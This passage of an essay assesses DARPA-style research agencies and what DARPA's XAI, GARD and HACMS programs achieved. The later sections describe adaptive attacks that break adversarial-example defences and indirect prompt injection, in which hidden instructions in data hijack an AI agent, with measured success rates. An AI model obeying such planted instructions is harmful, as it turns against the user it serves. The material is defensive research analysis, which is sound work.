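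The same review, the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), gave some of the credit to empowered managers and active project management. But it added that an agency might still fail with these features or succeed without them. That caution is reasonable for an agency six years old, but it also means that almost no result could have counted against the model.

The second review, published in August 2026, has more impressive figures. Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, reports that ARPA-E had given $4.2 billion to more than 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 new companies. Those companies had raised $15.2 billion from private investors. According to Grist, the review also found that about 40% of grants had a "crowding in" effect, in which other companies tried to copy a technology once a start-up had shown that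 it worked. But private investment is a cost that investors hope to recover, and some of it goes to companies that fail. Natron Energy, a battery company funded by ARPA-E, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024 but couldn't find the investors and closed in 2025.

Lowry (2026), in the Academies' news release *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, says that companies with an award gained more patents and follow-on funding than applicants without one. This is the comparison that made ARPA-E look good in the start-up study. Comparing award winners with companies that never applied would be a harder test.

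ARPA-E paid for the second review, and the National Academies (2026) disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised a firm that invests in clean energy, including some technologies with ARPA-E funding, and the other supervised people with ARPA-E grants. But Congress had left the committee free to recommend closing the agency, and the committee found faults. It wanted ARPA-E to report more openly on projects that missed their milestones. It also found that the agency now hires more people from national laboratories and more who are late in their careers, and that a large majority of its managers have never worked at a start-up. If the model depends on who the managers are, studies of those ARPA-E hired before 2015 may be of little use for judging how the agency performs today.

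For AI safety, evidence that grants change what scientists study may matter more than the patents. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of scientists who had won energy grants with those of similar scientists who had not. After the grant, the winners' work moved closer to the grant's topic. The effect was largest for ARPA-E and smaller for general calls from the NSF. We would expect scientists to write about what they are paid to study, and a change of topic doesn't make the research good. Still, an agency that wants more people to work on a neglected problem could probably attract them with a targeted program.

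### DARPA's own record in AI

DARPA's most ambitious early attempt at AI was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA planned to improve computer chips and architectures and use them to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It would then put those abilities into three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

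In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude that DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative did not achieve machine intelligence. Many of the individual technologies improved, but DARPA never managed to connect them as planned. The initiative is useful evidence because people remember it even though it failed to reach its goal. It isn't a clean test of the program-manager model, though, since it was a collection of programs whose leaders changed several times. Its history suggests that a large budget and a deadline can't make up for a goal that depends on breakthroughs in several fields at once.

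The Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) program is the success people usually mention. DARPA started it in 2003 to develop software that could help military staff with office work and learn from experience. The research institute SRI International led the largest project, CALO, with hundreds of researchers at universities and companies. SRI then spun off a company called Siri. Apple bought it in 2010 and put the company's voice assistant on the iPhone the following year.

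DARPA wanted PAL to produce an assistant that learned on the job, but the program's best-known success, Siri, relied heavily in its early form on hand-built knowledge of a few tasks, such as booking a restaurant. PAL's clearest contribution may have been to bring the right people together and pay them for several years. That is valuable, but a less directive funder might have done it too.

Paul Cohen, a computer scientist quoted by the Learning Agency, says that "countless" DARPA projects in AI failed to solve their problem but still advanced the field. He may well be right, but this is weak evidence that the model works, because almost any well-funded AI program would probably succeed by that standard.

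### Is it the manager?

Admirers of the model give much of the credit to the program manager. In a 2010 study of DARPA, Erica Fuchs argued that besides choosing projects, managers introduce researchers who wouldn't otherwise have met, and persuade other funders to take a new technology seriously by backing it. William Bonvillian, who has written widely on DARPA, stresses that managers start with the technology they want and work backwards to the research it needs. Either account would explain why DARPA might achieve more than a grant agency with the same budget. But as Goldstein and Kearney point out, most research on DARPA has been qualitative, so it has many of the same problems as case histories.

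Yerger (2024), in *A Case Study on DARPA*, is more sceptical. He accepts that DARPA is valuable and has advantages over other government bodies, but he doubts its independence will last, citing growing oversight by Congress, pressure to meet the military's short-term needs and the influence of established contractors. He also worries about relying on one expert per program, since nobody else in a small agency may know enough to notice when the expert is wrong.

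DARPA's successes may have causes other than the program-manager model. Its parent department buys a huge amount of technology, which gives successful programs a potential customer. DARPA's funding has also stayed fairly constant, as Yerger notes, so researchers can expect the agency to still exist when they finish. A reader commenting on the Learning Agency's article lists ample funding and potential adopters in the Defense Department among DARPA's advantages, and warns that calling an agency "ARPA-something" doesn't make it a DARPA. Selective memory could also explain some of DARPA's apparent success.

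ARPA-E offers a rough way to compare these explanations. It has managers much like DARPA's, but the Department of Energy doesn't buy batteries the way the Air Force buys aircraft. ARPA-E's funding is also less secure. Its budget has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million a year, and President Trump has repeatedly tried to shrink or eliminate it. If the managers alone explained DARPA's record, we might expect ARPA-E's companies to do well at both inventing things and selling them. If the customer mattered most, we would expect their inventions to struggle to find a market. The start-up study fits the second pattern better, since ARPA-E's companies had twice the patents but no clear commercial advantage. The sample is small and energy is a hard business, so the study only weakly suggests that good managers can get inventions made but that the inventions still need a customer.

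The Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency (HSARPA), which Congress created in 2002, is the usual example of a disappointing imitation of DARPA. It took DARPA's name and some of its legal powers, but by most accounts it never gained much independence from the Department of Homeland Security. Supporters of autonomous managers can attribute its failure to that lack of independence, but HSARPA also had no single large customer comparable to the armed forces, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right. Steven Buchsbaum, who helped launch the agency, complains that research funders have no incentive to publish conclusive data on why a project failed, and so they keep paying for ideas that somebody has already tried.

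When the University of Cambridge announced the start-up study, Goldstein herself said there was no evidence that the model would work well as a general fund for science and technology. That leaves open whether it suits a narrower mission such as AI safety.

It is too early to tell from ARIA whether the model works. Its spending has only recently risen sharply, so most of the work it has funded is recent or unfinished. An official review now could assess how well the agency is run, but not whether its programmes achieve more than ordinary grants would have. To make that easier to find out later, ARIA could draw lots among proposals that a Programme Director thinks are about equally good, then track the ones it rejects as well as the ones it funds. This would cost very little and would provide the random comparison that the studies of ARPA-E lack.

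## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program produce?

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence program, known as XAI, paid twelve teams between 2017 and 2021 to work on AI systems that could explain their decisions to their users. It produced many explanation methods, a public collection of software, and many experiments on whether explanations help. The experiments are probably the most valuable part, because they showed that people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

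### The plan

DARPA began planning XAI in 2015, as deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, was overtaking older methods that were easier to explain. Its first program manager was David Gunning, who had earlier run PAL, the program behind Siri. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and settling the goals, published its call for proposals in August 2016, and started work in May 2017. Gunning left halfway through, in 2019, and Matt Turek took over.

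The program was aimed at end users, who rely on an AI system they did not build. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious activity in large amounts of video. The software raises many false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which of its recommendations to pursue. A good explanation would help her see why the software flagged a clip and when it is likely to be wrong. DARPA wanted users to have "appropriate" trust in AI, which means relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

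Universities led seven of the eleven developer teams, and companies or research institutes led the other four. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Developers were to test their systems on problems they had chosen themselves during an 18-month first phase, then on common problems set by the evaluator during a 30-month second phase.

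DARPA put $11.1 million into XAI in fiscal year 2017, according to its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018). The 2019 edition of that exhibit lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019, and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. If DARPA received and spent what it asked for, the program cost about $73 million through September 2020, not including its final months. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told applicants to expect between $800,000 and $2 million per team per year. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or about $2 million a year, the top of that range.

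### Three ways to explain a model

DARPA assumed at the outset that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain. A decision tree, a series of simple questions, is easy to follow but often less accurate than a neural network. DARPA illustrated this trade-off with a graph it labelled "notional", so the graph represented a belief about the field rather than measurements. DARPA hoped to give engineers better options whether they prioritized accuracy or explainability, and it expected three kinds of method to help.

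The first was deep explanation, which changes or adds to a neural network so that it gives reasons along with answers. The team led by Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, matched individual neurons in an image-recognition network to concepts such as "wheel" and "handlebar". If those neurons were active when the network identified a bicycle, the system could report that the object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

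Interpretable models avoid the problem because people can inspect them directly. The University of Texas at Dallas built on a family of models that includes decision trees and used them to recognise what people were doing in cooking videos. Users could look at the model's reasoning, correct it and suggest a different explanation.

Model induction leaves the original system unchanged and builds a simpler model of how it behaves. Charles River Analytics first looked for the concepts a network was using, such as parts of a scene containing pedestrians. It then added or removed those concepts, recorded how the network's output changed, and turned the results into a short causal explanation for the user. The simpler model is only an approximation, and it may be wrong in the unusual cases where a user most needs help.

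The assumed trade-off was weaker than DARPA had expected. A method from the Berkeley team called "guided zoom" checks whether an image classifier is using the same kind of visual evidence as it did in training, and revises the answer if it isn't. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that the method raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% for birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% for dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% for aircraft. These are small gains on one type of task, but a strict trade-off would have produced losses.

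### What changed along the way

DARPA never tested the program's systems on a common set of problems. In 2016 Gunning had asked applicants to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project", and in March 2019 DARPA still planned to test the systems on government-chosen problems. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, explains that the program's leaders later decided they would learn more by letting teams explore different approaches in different fields.

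There is a good case for that decision, since a radiologist and a drone operator need very different explanations. But it left the program without its best way to compare teams. If one team helps doctors predict what software will output for an X-ray, and another helps students understand a video game, a manager can't tell which has the better method, so it is hard to move money towards the ideas that work.

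The evaluators, led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory, built an "explanation scoring system". It rates the design of a team's user study, including the task, the choice of participants, the hypothesis and the analysis. This is useful because many computer scientists have never run an experiment on people. A high score means the experiment was sound, but the explanation it tested could still be useless.

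The psychology team also fell short of its original goal. DARPA had asked it to review theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model that could predict an explanation's quality, and check the predictions against the developers' results. Gunning and colleagues write that the computational model "proved to be a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model of how an explanation affects a user's understanding, and how that understanding affects performance and trust. The evaluators used it to decide what to measure. A working computational model would have been much more useful, because developers could have screened out bad explanations without recruiting people to try each one.

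### Did the explanations help?

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided 1,900 through the experiments, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 worked on their own, often on a site that pays people for small online tasks. The evaluation plan called for comparing users who saw explanations with users of the same system who saw none, users who saw only partial explanations, and users of a conventional AI system.

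People preferred AI systems that explained themselves, but did not always perform better with them. According to Turek, explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. That last finding is encouraging for safety, since human supervision matters most when an AI system makes a mistake.

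Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on software that looks for collapsed lungs in medical images. The Rutgers method explained each decision by showing doctors a few chosen examples of what the software had learned. Radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is a success by the program's standards, because a doctor who can anticipate the software's answers is more likely to know when to doubt them, but it doesn't mean that the doctor makes better diagnoses.

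Some of the results on trust are harder to interpret, because more trust is good only if the system is reliable. An explanation that made people trust a faulty system would defeat the program's purpose. The Berkeley team found that letting users give a self-driving system advice, in the form of written rules, increased their trust much more than explanations did. Turek reports that the advice also made the driving safer, so the extra trust may have been justified.

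### An experiment with no clear winner

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. They watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank in the middle of a map and had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harming friends or taking damage.

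The agent had learned by trial and error over 30,000 games. For every possible action it estimated the total score it could expect in the future, and it then chose the action with the highest estimate. Normally such an agent produces a single number for each action, which tells an observer what it prefers but not why. The Oregon State agent learned six separate estimates, one for each type of reward, and added them up:

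Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and each Q on the right is the expected future score from one type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Suppose the agent estimates that attacking one fort will score +120 for harm to enemies and −50 for harm to friends, a total of 70, while attacking another will score +60 and 0, a total of 60. The agent picks the first. A bar chart of the separate estimates shows an observer that the agent chose this attack despite expecting more harm to its friends.

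The researchers compared these "reward bars" with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the agent's estimates. To make the maps, they altered one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the agent's estimates changed. One group of participants saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither.

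For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did and whatever explanation their group received. Afterward, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 such experiments. People who saw only one of the explanations did not do clearly better than those who saw neither.

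The predictions were much less encouraging. No group was consistently the best, and participants showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions. When the agent left a friend in danger and attacked an enemy elsewhere, 77% of participants guessed wrong. In two other decisions, every group did worse than random guessing. In three, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. One of these had a simple answer, that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Some of the people with more information tried to use all of it and reasoned their way to a wrong answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

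The most interesting result for safety was that eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking enemies. During training the agent had sometimes attacked at random, and its predictions still accounted for those accidents although it no longer made them. An average score can hide this kind of benefit, because someone checking an AI system for faults may need only one person to find each fault. But most of the people who saw the bars missed the flaw, even though the researchers had deliberately kept the game simple.

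The team used the rest of the program to find out what had gone wrong. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe building a new agent that planned by looking ahead, so users could see the futures it had considered, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. In a study of 22 people, those who could see these plans made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the agent's reasoning, while those who couldn't made 20.

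They then borrowed the after-action review, a procedure the US Army had developed in the 1970s. Users said what they thought the agent should do, watched what it did, explained why, and suggested improvements. When everyone saw the same explanations, people who followed this procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for those who didn't. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is more like teaching than delivering information.

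This seems to be a good example of what a four-year program can do. A team found that its first idea didn't work well, changed both the AI and the method, and ended with something better. An ordinary grant of the same length might have allowed this too, but XAI also required every developer team to test its explanations on people, a step machine learning researchers often skip.

### What outlasted the program

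In 2016 DARPA promised that XAI would end with a library of software modules, ready for "further refinement and transition into defense or commercial applications" (DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). The result is the XAI Toolkit, a public website that Gunning and colleagues describe as a collection of the program's code, papers, reports and lessons learned. The collection preserves the work, but users still have to choose a method and adapt it to their own systems. In May 2022 the Pentagon's testing office published a synopsis of the program (DOT&E's *XAI* (2022)). This suggests that the people who test military systems were interested in the program, but it doesn't show that they had adopted any of its work.

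The program also led to another one. DARPA described Assured Autonomy, which develops safety guarantees for machines that learn, as "an outgrowth" of XAI.

Gunning and colleagues say in their retrospective that XAI was a catalyst for research on explainable AI both inside and outside the program. They include both of the program's managers and the head of its evaluation team, so they are not neutral judges of its influence. The claim is probably true to some extent, since $73 million is a lot of money for a young field, and studies of energy research have found that targeted grants change what scientists work on. But the field had another reason to grow. Gunning told TechTalks (*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019) that deep learning had gone from "starting to become prominent" when the program began to being "sort of the only game in town". As more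 people used neural networks, more of them would have wanted explanations even without DARPA's funding.

### A "distant curiosity"

In their retrospective, Gunning and colleagues compare the mood of 2021 with that of 2015, when the press was full of speculation about superintelligence. They write that the "AI apocalypse has faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity." They thought people now had a more accurate view of what deep learning could and couldn't do.

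This judgment did not hold up, even at DARPA. By December 2024 the office that had run XAI was looking for people to think about existential risk from AI, and the British government now funds the AI Security Institute. This does not prove that a catastrophe is likely, and in 2021 it was reasonable to think that an image classifier or a game-playing tank would not cause one. But the remark was based on the limits of the systems then in use, which were not a good guide to what would come next.

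### Explanations for users and explanations for researchers

XAI's test was whether an explanation helped a user do a job. Much of today's research on understanding language models has a different goal. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a language model deals with a certain idea, suppress it, and check whether the model's answers change as expected. The experiment tests whether the researcher has described the computation correctly, and the audience is usually other researchers.

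An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. The examples that Rutgers showed to radiologists helped them predict the software's answers but revealed little about what happened inside it. A correct account of thousands of internal features would be little use to an analyst who has a minute to decide whether to report a video clip.

The difference matters most for faults that don't show up in normal use. An analyst who sees a good explanation for each ordinary decision could still miss a trojan, because its trigger never appears. Finding it requires deliberately searching the model. XAI did some of this work when Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding backdoors in collaboration with IARPA's TrojAI program.

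Raytheon BBN's work on matching neurons to concepts is the best candidate for an influence on mechanistic interpretability, since researchers who study language models also try to connect internal activity with recognisable concepts. But Gunning and Aha trace BBN's approach to a 2015 paper, published two years before XAI began funding research, so the similarity may only mean that both fields drew on the same earlier work. Gunning and colleagues claim credit for stimulating research on explainable AI in general, but not for starting this part of it. A stronger case would need later papers on language models that build on XAI's methods or acknowledge its funding.

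## What did DARPA's work on robust and verified systems produce?

DARPA has tried two very different ways of protecting systems from attackers. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which ended in 2024, looked for ways to stop attackers from fooling AI systems with adversarial examples. It left useful testing tools but no general defence. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began several years before GARD, used formal verification to keep hackers out of the conventional software that flies drones and helicopters. Professional hackers couldn't take over the resulting aircraft, but none of the program's proofs were about AI.

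### GARD's aims

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set three aims: a theory of why machine learning systems are so easy to fool, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic tests of which defence works best in a given situation. When it announced GARD, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA planned 48 months of work from December 2019, in one phase of 12 months and two of 18.

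GARD planned the kind of common tests that XAI abandoned. One technical area covered theory and defences, and the other covered the test platform. No organisation could win a place in both, so nobody would build the test for their own defence. A separate government evaluator would choose the scenarios and run the evaluations.

Bruce Draper, a professor of computer vision, took over GARD shortly before the research began because the manager who had set it up left unexpectedly. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, he said the program had about 15 partners. Universities did most of the work on algorithms and companies did most of the testing. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. That request covered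 only the program's last year, so it is a poor guide to the total cost. Intel, which led a team with Georgia Tech, described their four-year project only as "multimillion-dollar".

Draper also gave a reason for the government to pay for this work. He thought Silicon Valley had done little of it because most commercial AI wasn't safety-critical; a bad film recommendation, for example, hurts nobody. This partly answers Jason Matheny's question about whether someone else would do the work anyway. The answer was stronger when GARD started, because AI companies now sell systems that can do real damage if an attacker misleads them.

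### Why did published defences keep failing?

An attacker can try to fool an image classifier by slightly changing any of the numbers that make up an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of them. The defender has to cope with every combination of changes, because the attacker needs only one that works.

Researchers have often tested new defences only against attacks that already existed. For example, a defence might filter faint noise out of a picture before the classifier processes it. The filter may stop every attack in the literature, because nobody designed those attacks to get past it. But an attacker who knows about the filter can mount an adaptive attack by looking for an alteration that survives the filtering, which may make the defence worthless. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, concludes that tests without adaptive attackers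 are "of very limited utility", and that a good evaluation is an attempt to break the defence rather than to support its claims.

The advice was well known by then, but not everyone followed it. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack on a defence that a leading security conference had accepted, which cut the defended model's accuracy to zero. According to the paper, the weakness was obvious in advance because the defence's evaluation had departed from a published checklist. The result suggests that peer review was not reliably catching weak defences, though it doesn't show that every defence is this weak, because the paper chose an easy target.

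GARD's call regarded one existing defence, adversarial training, as promising. Ordinary training adjusts a model to make few errors on its training examples. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change to each example, then adjusts the model to cope with it. In symbols, it looks for the model settings θ that minimise

average over examples of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

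Here x is the input, y is the correct answer, δ is the attacker's change, L measures the model's error, and ε limits the size of the change. Because the model is trained against the worst change within that limit, it should resist any attack within the limit, including ones not yet invented.

Searching for the worst change slows training, and the protection depends on how the designer measures the size of a change. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, so a model trained to ignore faint noise across the whole image may still misread the sign.

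GARD aimed to produce defences without this limitation, but one of its rules fits badly with the lesson about adaptive attacks. Under the call, the program would rely exclusively on published attacks, and performers were not to develop new ones for their research. The testers could adapt published attacks to new conditions and add others as they came out. That is much better than a fixed list, but a defence could still pass because nobody had yet published the attack that would break it.

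### How robust did the systems become?

DARPA set numerical targets for GARD's defences. They depend on four measurements of a system's accuracy: N when nobody is attacking it, P under attack with no defence, B under attack with an existing defence, and M under attack with the new defence. From these, DARPA calculated two scores:

Share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

Improvement over the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

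A perfect defence scores 1 on the first measure. The table shows the minimum scores DARPA wanted, with the share recovered first and the improvement second.

| Type of input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally, 10% of the time under attack, and 30% of the time under attack with an existing defence. A new defence would have to reach 86% to recover 95% of the lost accuracy. Its improvement score would be its 76-point gain divided by the existing defence's 20-point gain, or 3.8, so it would meet both final targets for images.

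The second target is odd because it depends heavily on how well the existing defence works. If the existing defence recovered 50% of the lost accuracy, even a perfect new one would score only 2 and would fail. For sound and video, a perfect defence could reach 100 only if the existing one recovered no more than 1%. DARPA may have expected existing defences for sound and video to be close to useless, and it said it would consider the scores alongside other measures, such as the computing power required. Still, the share of lost accuracy recovered is the more informative target.

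DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists the tools the program produced but gives no scores against these targets. Matt Turek, who had managed XAI and was by then deputy director of the office that ran both programs, said in March 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks. This may well be true, but it only compares GARD's defences with others, and even the best available defence can be weak.

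Draper, GARD's manager, told the Open Source Initiative that he didn't expect anyone to find a defence that would be perfect forever, and that making a system more robust always reduces its accuracy a little. He also said that practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key provides, but nobody could yet say anything comparable about a neural network. He said GARD still had "a long way to go" towards its theoretical aim.

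### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

GARD made more visible progress on testing. In December 2021, DARPA released a set of free resources, the most important being the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Armory (DARPA, 2021). ART is a software library of standard attacks and defences for people who build AI systems. It covers altered inputs, corrupted training data, and attempts to copy a model or learn about its training data. Armory is for people who test AI systems, including ones they did not build. It runs a defence through a chosen scenario and records how well the defence performs.

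Armory uses ART's standard format for attacks and defences, so a tester can swap one attack for another without rewriting the experiment. This makes tests easier to repeat and makes it harder for the inventor of a defence to choose attacks that make it look good. Draper hoped ART would also speed up the response to new attacks, because users could install a new defence as soon as somebody had written it.

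GARD deserves only part of the credit for ART, which IBM had created earlier. Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the program "made it better". The 2020 survey also named four other libraries that did similar work. DARPA paid for improvements to ART and connected it to a serious test platform, which academics have little incentive to build.

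The release also included APRICOT, a set of images for studying printed patches that confuse object detectors in the real world. Google Research supplied a collection of "test dummies", defences that the researchers already knew were broken. Newcomers can practise finding the faults in these before testing their own defences. Many published defences failed because of poor testing, so the collection may have been one of the most useful things GARD paid for.

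DARPA meant the tools to outlive its funding, with IBM maintaining ART and the contractor Two Six Technologies maintaining Armory. ART became a "graduated" project of the Linux Foundation's AI group, a sign that it had an active community. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, an index entry from about 2025 for the original Armory software, lists 227 downloads in a month and no code changes in the previous year. A notice in the software sends outsiders to a newer version, so people may still be using Armory, but these figures suggest that the platform DARPA tested its own teams on never became very popular.

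### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

GARD concentrated on images, sound and video. Much of the concern has since moved to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act for a user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a database entry, and the agent may follow them instead of the user's. Adversarial examples exploit a similar weakness. The attacker controls part of the input, and the system can't reliably tell which part to distrust.

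*CausalArmor* (2026) tested defences against an attacker who could read an agent's conversation with its user and plant instructions tailored to it. With no defence, the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time against an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Repeating the prompt reduced the success rate only to 72.7%. PiGuard, a classifier that looks for malicious instructions, reduced it to 5.6%, but the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 55.1%. The paper's own method did best, reducing the success rate to 3.7% while the agent scored 71.0% on ordinary tasks.

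This is a large improvement with a small downside. But the inventors ran the test themselves, and their attacker adapted to the conversation rather than using knowledge of how the defence works to design an attack around it. Even a 3.7% success rate is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give about a 52% chance of at least one success.

DARPA doesn't seem to regard the problem as solved either. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* reports that DARPA and the NSF have started a joint program, AI Forge, whose three main challenges are adversarial robustness, interpretability and control.

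### A kernel with a proof

HACMS had an easier target than GARD, because people can often write down exactly what conventional software should do, but it was still ambitious. In 2011 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* that many such attacks exploit coding errors, and that DARPA hoped formal verification could eliminate whole classes of these errors. Two of the three worked at DARPA, so this is the program's own account. The third, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive.

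The most important piece of software in HACMS was a microkernel called seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the computer's memory and which programs can communicate, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can usually take over everything else. A microkernel is a kernel made as small as possible, and seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code.

seL4's developers, at the research organisation now called Data61, proved that its code does what its specification says. That rules out many common errors, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. They also proved that a program running on seL4 can't change data or gain powers without permission, and that an engineer can divide the computer into partitions that don't interfere with each other. They then showed that the machine code behaves the same way as the human-written code, so users don't have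 to trust the software that translates one into the other.

The verified kernel seL4 was only about 10% slower than a similar unverified kernel at passing a standard message, taking 227 processor cycles compared with 206.

Fisher and colleagues say that DARPA had the confidence to fund HACMS because seL4 and a verified compiler called CompCert already existed. HACMS added evidence that engineers could use such software in a working aircraft.

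### Six weeks to break in

HACMS began by hiring professional hackers, known as a red team, to attack its vehicles. The hackers had six weeks and full access to the documentation and source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a commercial quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

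The researchers then spent 16 months rebuilding the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of it in a new programming language that prevents memory errors, and proved that the aircraft would ignore any command that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks, again with the source code, and couldn't disrupt the quadcopter remotely. The new software had only about 80% of the original's GPS navigation, so it was not yet a complete replacement.

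For the next, harder test, the researchers added a second computer to the quadcopter, installed seL4 on it and divided it into two partitions. One held the verified software that communicated with the ground, and the other held an ordinary Linux system running an unverified camera program. The red team started with full administrator powers inside the Linux partition, as if they had already hacked it. After six weeks they still couldn't get out of the partition or interfere with flight. During a flight, they attacked from inside the partition and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

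The same approach worked on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. DARPA flew it with HACMS software 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. The red team couldn't take over the helicopter in this second round of tests either. HACMS later added a verified "geofence", which overrides the other software if the helicopter is about to leave its permitted area. Neither malware that a maintenance worker had loaded nor a camera that arrived infected could make the helicopter leave that area.

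The results are impressive, and the test was much tougher than most security products face, but they don't show that the aircraft were impossible to hack. The program assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and the red team's trials of the quadcopter excluded attacks that needed physical access. An enemy could still jam the radio or steal an operator's credentials. A hostile government could also spend much longer than six weeks on an attack.

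### Why didn't everyone do this?

Proving software correct takes a lot of work. The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine improving their tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines per line of code. At the same rate, proving a million lines of code correct would take 1,100 person-years. This estimate is crude, because some software is easier to verify. The certiKOS hypervisor, for example, needed about nine lines of proof per line of code. But large modern systems have many millions of lines, and a 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide.

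HACMS coped with this by limiting full proofs to a few critical parts. For most of the flight software, it settled for weaker guarantees that tools could check with little effort, such as the absence of memory errors. It used the kernel to isolate software that nobody had verified. Fisher and colleagues also recommend writing the code and the proof together, because verifying an existing program is much harder.

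A proof can also cover less than people expect. John Regehr, a computer scientist, tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a partly verified compiler. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. The verified middle section held up very well, even after about six years of computing time. The proof was right about what it covered, but users relied on the other parts too.

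In slides presented at a security conference, Fisher (2025) lists nine later DARPA programs, whose aims include reading data safely and fixing old software. Progress in automation could make verification much cheaper, and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has looked at using AI to write the proofs it requires.

Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't solve the problem GARD faced, because a proof needs a specification and nobody can define "pedestrian" as a precise condition on 150,000 pixel values. An engineer can prove that a camera program will never write to the wrong part of memory, but the program may still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow.

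Assured Autonomy, the DARPA program that grew partly out of XAI, sought guarantees for systems with learning components, which are harder to verify. A learning component has no complete specification, and if it keeps learning in use, its behaviour may drift from what engineers tested. The HACMS geofence suggests one way round this. Engineers don't need to prove that an AI pilot always makes good decisions if they can prove that a simpler system will keep it inside a safe area. This works well for physical boundaries, but it's unclear what the equivalent of a geofence would be for a language model giving advice.

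### DARPA's current programs

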